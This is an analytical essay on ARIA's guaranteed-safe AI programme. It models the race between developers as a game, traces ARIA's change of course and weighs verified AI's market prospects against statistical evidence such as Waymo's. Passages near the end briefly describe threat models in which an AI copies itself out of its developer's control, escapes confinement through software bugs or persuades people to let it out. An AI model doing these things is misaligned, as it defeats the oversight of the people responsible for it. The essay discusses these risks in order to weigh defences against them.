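A longer delay can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a deadlock. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by racing whatever the other does, but both would be better off if both held back. In a deadlock, both players prefer an open race to a shared safe path, so neither wants an agreement. The table applies Dalrymple's assumptions to his three cases and to a plan exactly at his stated limits.

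| Case | T | a0 | Overall share a | Payoff if both hold back | Payoff for racing alone | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception in 2024 | 30 years | 3% | 23% | 0.23 | 0.49 | Deadlock |
| The stated limits | 15 years | 5% | 49% | 0.48 | 0.50 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| Perception after success | 13 years | 6% | 54% | 0.53 | 0.50 | Stag hunt |
| Reality after success | 10 years | 16.9% | 66% | 0.66 | 0.51 | Stag hunt |

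Under these assumptions, the game is a stag hunt only when the overall share is above about 50.5 per cent, and it is a deadlock when the share is below about 28 per cent. The stated limits are therefore slightly too generous. A plan that delivers 5 per cent of the value has to finish within about 14 years, and one that takes 15 years has to deliver about 9 per cent.

### Why delay matters more than the gap

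If verified AI delivered no value during the ten years, the overall share would fall from 66 to 59 per cent, and the game would still be a stag hunt. Extending the restriction by about three years would lower the share by the same amount. The next table shows how much interim value the players need for restrictions of different lengths.

| Length of the restriction | Smallest a0 that gives a stag hunt |
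|---|---|
| 13 years or less | None |
| 15 years | 9% |
| 20 years | 23% |
| 30 years | 37% |
| Permanent | 51% |

Dalrymple holds the share a0 fixed, although it could easily shrink because frontier AI is improving quickly. Even if a0 started at 16.9 per cent and halved every year, the overall share over ten years would still be about 61 per cent. So the widening gap behind the objection to the beachhead plan does little harm in this calculation, as long as the restriction ends on time.

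The result depends heavily on that last condition. The formula assumes that after T years the players get everything they would have had without the agreement, with no lasting lag. If the defensive work takes longer than planned, each extra year loses about 2.5 points at first, and twenty years is too long unless verified AI delivers almost a quarter of unconstrained AI's value. The formula also assumes that unconstrained AI is equally valuable every year before discounting. If its value grows, the early years make up less of the total, so waiting loses a smaller share.

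The tolerable delay also depends heavily on the interest rate. With no interim value, the players could wait almost 70 years at 1 per cent, 13 years at 5.33 per cent, and about seven years at 10 per cent. At 20 per cent, which is nearer to the return that investors in a risky start-up might want, they could wait less than four years. In the podcast interview Dalrymple pointed out that governments have begun to accept lower rates when they think about climate change, and that the same attitude to AI would allow a much longer pause. A company that has to raise money every year is unlikely to accept such low rates.

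### The odds of an accident

The 50 per cent chance of an accident is the most disputable number in the appendix. Dalrymple calls it "minimally confident", meaning that it is never very far from the truth, whichever outcome occurs. He doesn't claim to have estimated it from evidence about AI. Choosing 50 per cent is a reasonable way to express ignorance, but a government or company deciding whether to race will use its own estimate.

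Under the ten-year plan, the game is a stag hunt only if mainstream AI has more than about a 34 per cent chance of an accident. Under the 13-year plan, the chance must be above 47 per cent, so the game is only just a stag hunt even with Dalrymple's figure. A player who puts the risk at 10 per cent would accept a restriction of only about two years. If the risk were above roughly 93 per cent, a player on the ten-year plan should hold back even if the rival races.

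Dalrymple also tested other accident odds on a second chart, using an interest rate of 1 per cent. At that rate, the ten-year plan becomes a stag hunt once the risk passes about 9 per cent. So a patient player with moderate fears could reach the same decision as an impatient player with severe ones. Better verified products would not change the decision of a player who is both impatient and relaxed about the risk, because even a perfect record in grid control is not evidence of how dangerous unconstrained AI is.

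### Trusting the other side

A stag hunt has a good equilibrium, but the players may not reach it. In the ten-year case, holding back is the better choice only if a player is at least 57 per cent sure that the rival will do the same. In the 13-year case, the player must be at least 87 per cent sure.

Dalrymple explained in the interview that this trust has several layers. A player has to believe that the rival understands the danger, since a rival who doesn't will race. The player also has to believe that the rival knows this, or the rival may race to avoid being left behind. He thought the heads of the frontier laboratories already had this common knowledge, but that not all the key decision makers did.

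Dalrymple wanted the toolkit's language and proof checker to be open, so that rivals could check certificates from each other's AI systems and confirm that they were complying with agreed rules. *Davidad's Provably Safe AI Architecture*, an early response to the thesis, welcomed this as a way to change the incentives behind "the current race to the bottom". But a certificate for one system doesn't rule out a second, secret system. Agreement also gets harder as the number of players grows. If five rivals each have an independent 90 per cent chance of holding back, the chance that all five do is 59 per cent.

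RAND modelled the race and came to a less hopeful conclusion. It weighed the advantage of being first against dangers such as uncontrolled AI and war between great powers, and suggested that incentives will continue to favour acceleration.

Without an agreement, Dalrymple's numbers support the original objection, because a lone developer on the safe path gets 0.08, compared with 0.28 for joining the race. His 5 per cent threshold therefore doesn't show whether customers would choose a verified product with 5 per cent of the value of an unverified one. They wouldn't, unless a regulator or the consequences of failure ruled out the unverified product.

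### How ARIA changed course

The largest award in the original plan was £18 million for machine learning. It would have gone to one non-profit, which would have adapted frontier models to write world models, search for proofs and train controllers that are easy to verify. Dalrymple expected this work to make AI safer but also easier to misuse, so he wanted a secure site and a board whose only task was to make sure the benefits to society outweighed the risks. ARIA offered to pay up to five teams to spend three and a half months preparing full proposals.

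In November 2025 ARIA cancelled the award because frontier models had improved faster than Dalrymple expected. He had already concluded that ARIA would probably reject every applicant, but it hadn't occurred to him that he could call off the competition so late until ARIA's chief technology officer suggested stopping it immediately.

Dalrymple focused instead on the programme's tools, which he planned to release as open source. Frontier developers need hard new tasks to train their models on, and proving that a firewall is secure is a good one. Training on such tasks would make their next models better at using the tools. A verified firewall was also his leading idea for a demonstration. Power grids, water systems and air traffic control once sent their signals over dedicated wires but now often use the internet, so an attacker can reach them from anywhere. The choice suited ARIA's incoming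 chief executive, Kathleen Fisher, who had led the HACMS programme.

ARIA next dropped its planned call for physical applications, early in 2026, though it let existing projects finish. One of these teams had interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and had built mathematical models of those chains. ARIA explained that it had wanted to demonstrate a much safer way to deploy AI than a general-purpose chat service. That plan relied on the hope that developers would not make the most dangerous AI openly available, and the pace of progress had proved that hope false.

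This reason weakens the bargain more than the cancelled award does. If anyone can obtain a dangerous model, a promise between a few leading developers no longer keeps such models behind a gatekeeper. The game then has far more than two players, and some have no interest in an agreement.

Dalrymple became an adviser and Ammann took over as director. In her thesis of May 2026, Ammann moved the £18 million into tools and made cybersecurity the first application. She wrote that "timely international consensus on a gatekeeper workflow has become less likely", and that the programme would instead concentrate on making society more resilient. She set no new limits to replace the 15 years and 5 per cent. The programme ends in 2027.

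### Overtaken or adapted

One reading is that frontier AI overtook the plan, much as the objection predicted. In 2024 Dalrymple expected his method to be most useful while AI was far more capable than the best people but people could still contain it. He thought this period would last six or seven years if nobody slowed down, but even his optimistic case needed ten. The plan therefore depended on someone holding back frontier AI for several years. By May 2026, a little over two years after the thesis, ARIA thought the necessary consensus was less likely to come in time. It also gave up the planned demonstrations in physical industries, which would have been the most direct public test of whether a grid operator or a drug maker would buy verified AI.

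The other reading is that the programme adapted well. By switching to tools, ARIA kept the part of the work that benefits from frontier progress. Ammann still hopes to return to energy, transport and medical devices once the tools are good enough, and has not ruled out another call for applications in 2027.

Both readings are right about different parts of the programme. The technical work adapted, but events overtook the strategy of persuading rivals to wait. Faster progress even improved the terms of an agreement to wait, though nobody now expects to reach one in time. If AI cut the defensive work from ten years to five, the players would keep 81 per cent of the value instead of 66, and holding back would make sense once the chance of an accident reached 20 per cent instead of 34. But the same progress leaves less time to negotiate and makes capable models more widely available.

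Using frontier models also creates a new dependence on their steerability. Ammann lists as an open question whether they will remain "reasonably steerable through 2030". A proof checker can reject an invalid proof, but it can't make an uncooperative model search for a valid one.

It is too early to judge the new plan by results. ARIA's *Funding opportunities* describes a £20 million call for three to six teams, each with roughly £2.5 million to £3.5 million, to build security software with machine-checked proofs of its most important properties. They will work in eight-week cycles, and a separate team will attack each system. The first round of applications closed in July 2026, and ARIA said afterwards that it would name the winners in the coming months. It also opened the call to rolling applications until the end of October, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*. Teams chosen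 from that round would have about a year, or six cycles, before the programme ends to show that a production system with a proof can survive a determined attack.

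## Whether a widening gap defeats the niche strategy

The teams that ARIA picks to build verified security software could all succeed and still leave verified AI far behind the frontier. The original objection would count that as failure. But a widening gap could end in four different ways, and they are not equally bad for the plan:

- Unverified AI takes the niche itself.
- Verified AI keeps the niche but never leaves it.
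- Verified AI leaves the niche, but only after the most dangerous period of AI development.
- Verified AI never becomes general, but it makes infrastructure harder to attack.

Losing the niche would be the worst of these, because every later step depends on the revenue and experience that developers gain there.

### When statistics can replace proof

A niche is protected if assurance is a condition of sale. A smart-card maker who wants a certificate at the top levels of the Common Criteria has to use formal methods, and a rival with more capable AI has to meet the same requirement. In an unprotected niche, customers and regulators want evidence of low risk but don't insist on proof, so sellers will offer whatever convincing evidence costs least.

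Driverless cars looked like a promising early market for verified AI. Failures kill people, regulators are cautious, and engineers understand braking and steering well. Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* lists autonomous vehicles as a current or near-future application. But Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, has made its public case for safety with statistics.

Waymo's latest peer-reviewed comparison covers 56.7 million miles with nobody at the wheel. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) compares Waymo's crash rates with human benchmarks for eleven types of crash. Human Progress reports that Waymo's cars had 96 per cent fewer injury crashes at intersections, 92 per cent fewer crashes with pedestrians and 82 per cent fewer with cyclists. eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good*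 adds that they caused 85 per cent fewer suspected serious injuries.

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), an independent preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), reached a similar conclusion in July 2026. Companies had to tell the US government about even trivial contact with their cars, whereas police never heard about more than half of all American crashes in 2019. To account for this difference, the researchers read descriptions of 736 incidents involving highly automated cars and asked whether a reasonable person would have called the police if the car had carried no expensive sensors and no famous name. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 22 per cent.

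By this measure, Waymo's driverless cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas, according to Smart Cities Dive. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports that the cars drove roughly 50 million miles. Over that distance, Waymo had about 64 such crashes, where human drivers would have had about 200. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) reports that the reduction ranged from 76 per cent in Phoenix to 35 per cent in San Francisco. In Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo did slightly worse than human drivers.

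The IIHS result depends on the researchers' judgment and on mileage figures that Waymo supplied. Other methods avoid these weaknesses. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) uses only the mix of crash types, so it needs no mileage figures, and it supports the same conclusion. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes an analysis of insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles. Property damage claims were 88 per cent lower than for human drivers, and bodily injury claims were 92 per cent lower. Even compared with recent cars that have driver-assistance systems, the reductions were 86 and 90 per cent.

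The evidence is weaker on deaths. If human drivers had one fatal crash per 100 million miles, a fleet would have to drive about 300 million miles without one to show with 95 per cent confidence that it was safer. In September 2026, Waymo claimed 82 per cent fewer injury crashes over 271 million miles, according to Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026), but the claim has not been peer reviewed. Waymo's record also includes at least one death. *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*, a report on Tucson.com, describes a motorcyclist who died in September 2025 after running into the back of a Waymo car and falling into the path of another vehicle.

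Statistics from one setting may not apply to another. The IIHS study excluded freeways because Waymo ran no driverless cars on them in those years. Waymo later started driverless freeway service, but had to pause it in May 2026 to fix how its cars handled construction sites. A proof could have failed in the same way if its world model had left out construction sites.

### What regulators accepted

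In June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for fully driverless systems. A system must drive at least as well as a competent human, and its maker must demonstrate this with simulation, track tests and trials on real roads, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The maker also needs a safety case, which Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes as a structured, evidence-based argument that the vehicle is safe enough to sell. The safety case could include a proof, but the rules as described don't require one.

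California also asks for a safety case. Under the rules in California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a company must test a car-sized vehicle for 50,000 miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one before it can apply for commercial deployment. This is a very weak statistical test, because at the human crash rate in the IIHS study, an average driver has about a two-in-three chance of covering 100,000 miles without a police-reported crash. Most of the assurance therefore has to come from the safety case and from monitoring the cars after deployment.

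Waymo's statistics compare its cars with all human drivers, including people who are drunk or half asleep, while the UN standard is a "competent and careful human driver", according to Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). Regulators have nevertheless opened the market without waiting for proof. A company that now offers a verified car has to persuade customers to pay extra for a guarantee against crashes that are already much rarer than with human drivers.

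The same rules also slow down unverified AI. The UN rules forbid driving systems from relying on learning that changes them in real time. In California, each of seven kinds of change requires a new version of the permit, more mileage and more documents, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026). So an unverified rival in a regulated market may also run a model well behind the frontier. The gap between the products a buyer can choose from there could be much smaller than the gap between a research laboratory's newest model and a verified product.

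### Where a good record isn't enough

Statistics work for cars because there are many of them and crashes are common enough to count but usually minor. But suppose an aviation regulator wants fewer than one catastrophic software failure in a billion flight hours. To be 95 per cent confident of that from experience alone, a manufacturer would need about three billion hours without one. A fleet of 1,000 airliners, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would take 1,000 years to fly that many. So aviation authorities demand detailed evidence about how a company specified, built and tested its software, and now let it replace some tests with proofs.

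A good record is also poor evidence that a system will withstand an attack. Insurers can learn a lot from Waymo's mileage about how its cars handle ordinary traffic, because other drivers don't search the software for its worst weakness, as a hacker would. A power grid has both problems, since a country has only one national grid, severe failures are rare, and hostile governments would like to cause them.

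Verified AI can therefore keep a protected niche despite a very large capability gap, but it may lose an unprotected one even if the gap is small. It could keep or lose medical devices, because clinical trials already let regulators count failures for some products. Grid control and security software look like more secure niches for verified AI than driving did.

A market that accepts AI on statistical evidence can also close suddenly. Teoh and colleagues recall that Uber and Cruise each shut down their driverless programmes because of a single notorious crash. Another such crash might make regulators more interested in proof, but only if the proof covered the kind of failure that caused the crash.

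### Buyers who always want more

If verified AI keeps a niche such as grid control, its chances of expanding beyond it depend on what the next customers need. When a grid controller already meets its limits at a reasonable cost, a more capable one can improve little.

Other buyers need to outperform their competitors. A company that uses AI to write advertisements wants them to be more persuasive than its rivals' advertisements, a laboratory wants to make a discovery before anyone else, and a software company wants to release a feature first. The capability these buyers need rises with what their rivals can buy, so no fixed level of capability is enough. For them, a widening gap defeats the niche strategy unless the verified product contains a current frontier model.

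Even then, someone has to write a specification. Ammann concedes that chatbots are out of reach because natural language is such an open domain that formally specifying safety "seems intractable". She also excludes problems that depend on what particular people do, unless their behaviour averages out. A grid operator can predict the evening demand of a million households fairly well, but nobody can predict whether one customer will act on a chatbot's advice. Ammann thinks the approach suits power grids, supply chains and the management of research and development, and that the number of valuable domains science understands well enough for it is larger than people expect.

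A verified product might do only one job, but she makes a good point that the process for making them could be general. People would use the same tools to write a world model and a specification for a port, a water network or a drug factory, and together the products could cover a large part of the economy.

One commenter on her reply asked what fraction of economically valuable work this would be, but the discussion didn't produce an estimate. The closest figure is the 15 per cent of the economy that Dalrymple mentioned in his podcast interview as an example, not a measurement. If the true figure is near 15 per cent, verified AI could become a very large industry and still be absent from most of the work people do with AI.

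How much narrow applications are worth together also depends on how much each costs to make. Suppose, for illustration, that the most valuable application is worth £1 billion a year, the second is worth half as much, the third a third as much, and so on.

| Number of applications | Value of the last one | Total value a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | £100 million | £2.9 billion |
| 100 | £10 million | £5.2 billion |
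| 1,000 | £1 million | £7.5 billion |

If the specification and world model for each application cost £10 million a year to write and maintain, developers should stop after about a hundred applications. If AI cut that cost to £1 million, they could go on to a thousand, but the total value would rise by only 44 per cent. Ammann's argument is much stronger if value is spread more evenly, so that the thousandth application is worth nearly as much as the tenth.

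The hardest specifications concern people's minds. Another commenter asked how anyone could specify that an AI system must not exploit human psychology. Someone in the thread suggested assuming that people are safe from any manipulative message shorter than some number of bits. Ammann's uniqueness proofs allow a system only one bit per answer, so limiting the number of answers would keep the total below that threshold. Even a thousand answers would give the system no more freedom than choosing the words of a paragraph.

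The person who suggested this acknowledged that nobody knows a safe number of bits, and that a system could pass extra information through the time it takes to answer. The scheme might work for an engineering problem with one provably best solution, but it would exclude essays, advice and conversation, which many people use chatbots for, because they have no single right answer.

Verified AI can probably spread from its first niche to others where people can write down what they want. It is unlikely to follow frontier AI into general work, even if it catches up in capability.

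### Arriving too late

Ammann describes the danger that guaranteed-safe AI is meant to address as a range of capability. The range begins where AI can greatly help malicious people cause large-scale harm. It includes systems that might copy themselves out of their developer's control, and systems that can do AI research and improve themselves. If verified AI becomes widely available only after such systems have spread, it can't prevent the harm they do before then.

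Counting from the end of 2026, the rough estimates given earlier suggest that verified AI would come into routine use in a software niche in mid-2029 and in infrastructure at the end of 2031. A company that started with software and then moved to infrastructure might not finish until 2033 or 2034.

Forecasts of dangerous capability vary far more than that. OpenAI has set a public target for an automated AI researcher. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has estimated the chance that an AI system will build its own successor with no human involvement, The Decoder reports. Metaculus forecasters predict when the first general AI system will appear. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the slowest of these forecasts. It asked when artificial general intelligence would arrive. The institute defines this as AI that outperforms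 the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 2028 | OpenAI's target for an automated AI researcher |
| End of 2028 | Clark gives about 60 per cent odds that AI will have built its own successor |
| Mid-2029 | Verified AI becomes routine in a software niche |
| End of 2031 | Verified AI becomes routine in infrastructure |
| October 2032 | Metaculus forecast for the first general AI system, as of July 2026 |
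| 2047 | Median forecast for artificial general intelligence, superforecasters |
| 2050 | Median forecast for artificial general intelligence, experts |

The last two dates are conditional on artificial general intelligence arriving before 2100. AI could also automate much of AI research long before it outperforms top professionals in every occupation, and the institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. The slow forecasts are therefore weak evidence that dangerous capability is decades away.

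On OpenAI's timetable, verified AI would be more than a year late even in software. Automated researchers could speed up the remaining work only slightly. In the infrastructure estimate, specifications and world models take the first two years, and certification and persuading operators take the other three. Even if AI finished all the remaining modelling instantly in March 2028, verified AI would be ready for infrastructure about nine months earlier, in early 2031.

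If the slow forecasts are right, verified AI would have more than fifteen years to spread after becoming routine in infrastructure. Strong formal methods took about that long to become routine in a single favourable industry, so verified AI might still not reach general use in that time without a lot of help from AI.

The greatest threat to the plan is timing, which has little to do with the gap. A verified product that matched the frontier from 2034 onwards would still come too late for a danger that began in 2028. In the thesis, Ammann implicitly accepts some of this delay by expecting the most consequential applications to come after the programme ends, from other people who build on its tools.

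But verified AI can help before it matures. DeepMind's agents have already verified the cryptographic core of Signal, and a few such proofs in the right places could reduce the damage from an early attack.

### Making infrastructure harder to attack

The case for verified software has become much easier to make as AI has become better at breaking ordinary software. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI Cybersecurity Solicitation* (2026) cites Anthropic's November 2025 account of the first reported espionage campaign orchestrated by AI. It also cites the company AISLE's January 2026 announcement that it had discovered 12 out of 12 vulnerabilities in OpenSSL, the encryption software that most websites kept using when miTLS failed to catch on. In the next three months, Anthropic published work on Claude and Firefox's security, and launched Project Glasswing to secure critical software.

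Defenders can use the same AI to find and repair flaws, but attackers need only one flaw that the defenders missed. Suppose a program has 100 exploitable flaws and the defenders' AI finds 90. If the attackers' AI has a 20 per cent chance of finding each of the other ten, it has an 89 per cent chance of finding at least one. Even if the defenders found 99, the attackers would have a 20 per cent chance of finding the last one. A proof can rule out all flaws of a given type at once, which is ARIA's main reason for preferring proofs to patching flaws one at a time.

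Verified software would give defenders fewer places to watch, but attackers could still target whatever the proof left out, such as the hardware, unverified programs nearby or the staff. Spectre, for example, affected processors whose makers already used formal verification heavily. Ammann's suggestion that verified software could let defenders leave this "cat-and-mouse game entirely" is therefore too optimistic.

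A widening gap also does less harm here than anywhere else. A firewall that provably discards every malformed message does so even if a superhuman AI system sent the message. A more capable attacker may find a false assumption behind the proof, but it can't find a counterexample to a true theorem. The firewall's owners will have to keep checking the assumptions, but they won't need a more capable firewall each time frontier AI advances.

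Customers are less certain to pay. ARIA is a public funder, and many warnings about AI-driven attacks come from companies that sell AI or security. Software firms still bear little of the cost of their bugs, and a company that ships new code every week may prefer cheaper protection. The most likely early buyers are organizations with a lot to lose and control over their own systems, such as cloud providers, armed forces and messaging services.

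Hatfield-Dodds would welcome better software security and thinks AI might change the economics enough to bring it about. But he considers this "not really an AI safety agenda", although he later added that it could be part of one. This fits his complaint that supporters generalise from closed domains to advanced AI. Verifying a firewall, for example, doesn't show how to guarantee the behaviour of a general AI agent.

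Another commenter replied that security and AI safety can't be separated. The commenter argued that the leading developers are nowhere near secure enough to stop a determined government from stealing their models, so even if a developer built a trustworthy AI system, a stolen copy could be used against the developer's plans. Software security also matters to researchers who want to confine an AI system that may be working against them, because the system could escape through an ordinary bug.

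This is persuasive for theft, sabotage and escape, but it doesn't help with an AI system that convinces people to let it out, or one that people have willingly put in charge of something important. Hatfield-Dodds is right that secure infrastructure would leave the central problem unsolved, but it would remove several ways for that problem to cause a catastrophe.

### What could change the outcome

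Developers and governments could still make each outcome more or less likely. The table gives a rough view of three commonly proposed changes.

| Outcome | Mandates or liability | A slowdown at the frontier | Frontier models inside verified products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unverified AI takes the niche | Helps if the rule demands proof | Helps slightly | Helps the verified product to match its rival's performance |
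| Verified AI never leaves the niche | Opens markets where people can write specifications | Changes little | Removes most of the lag but still requires specifications |
| Verified AI leaves too late | Could add years of rule-making | Helps most | Saves months |
| Verified AI only protects infrastructure | Creates paying customers | Gives defenders more time | Lets defenders verify more code |

A supplier can do most to close the capability gap by putting a frontier model behind a gatekeeper. But it would then depend on a frontier developer, which could raise the price, restrict access or start selling its own gatekeeper. Using an open-weight model avoids that dependence but leaves the supplier about four months behind the frontier, a lag few grid operators would notice.

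A slowdown would have to push back OpenAI's target date by almost four years for verified AI to be in routine use across infrastructure before anyone built an automated researcher. A pause by a few companies would not stop attackers from using open-weight models that are already public, so the need for verified software would remain. Dalrymple's payoff model suggests that players who fear an accident could find even a longer delay worthwhile, but they would all have to trust one another to keep to it.

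The effect of a mandate depends heavily on its wording. The UN took roughly ten years to finalise its rules for driverless vehicles, and those rules still let a manufacturer use tests and trials, rather than formal proof, to argue that a vehicle is safe. If governments want proof for the software that runs a power grid, they will probably have to require it explicitly and specify which properties it must cover.

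Liability would work through insurance. An insurer can use claims from millions of miles of driving to set a premium for a driverless taxi, even if no one has proved anything about it. It has no comparable record for an AI system that might black out a country, so it would have good reason to offer a lower premium to an operator with a proof. But the damage from a national blackout could far exceed what any operator or insurer could pay, and a company that expects a disaster to bankrupt it has little financial reason to spend money making one less likely.
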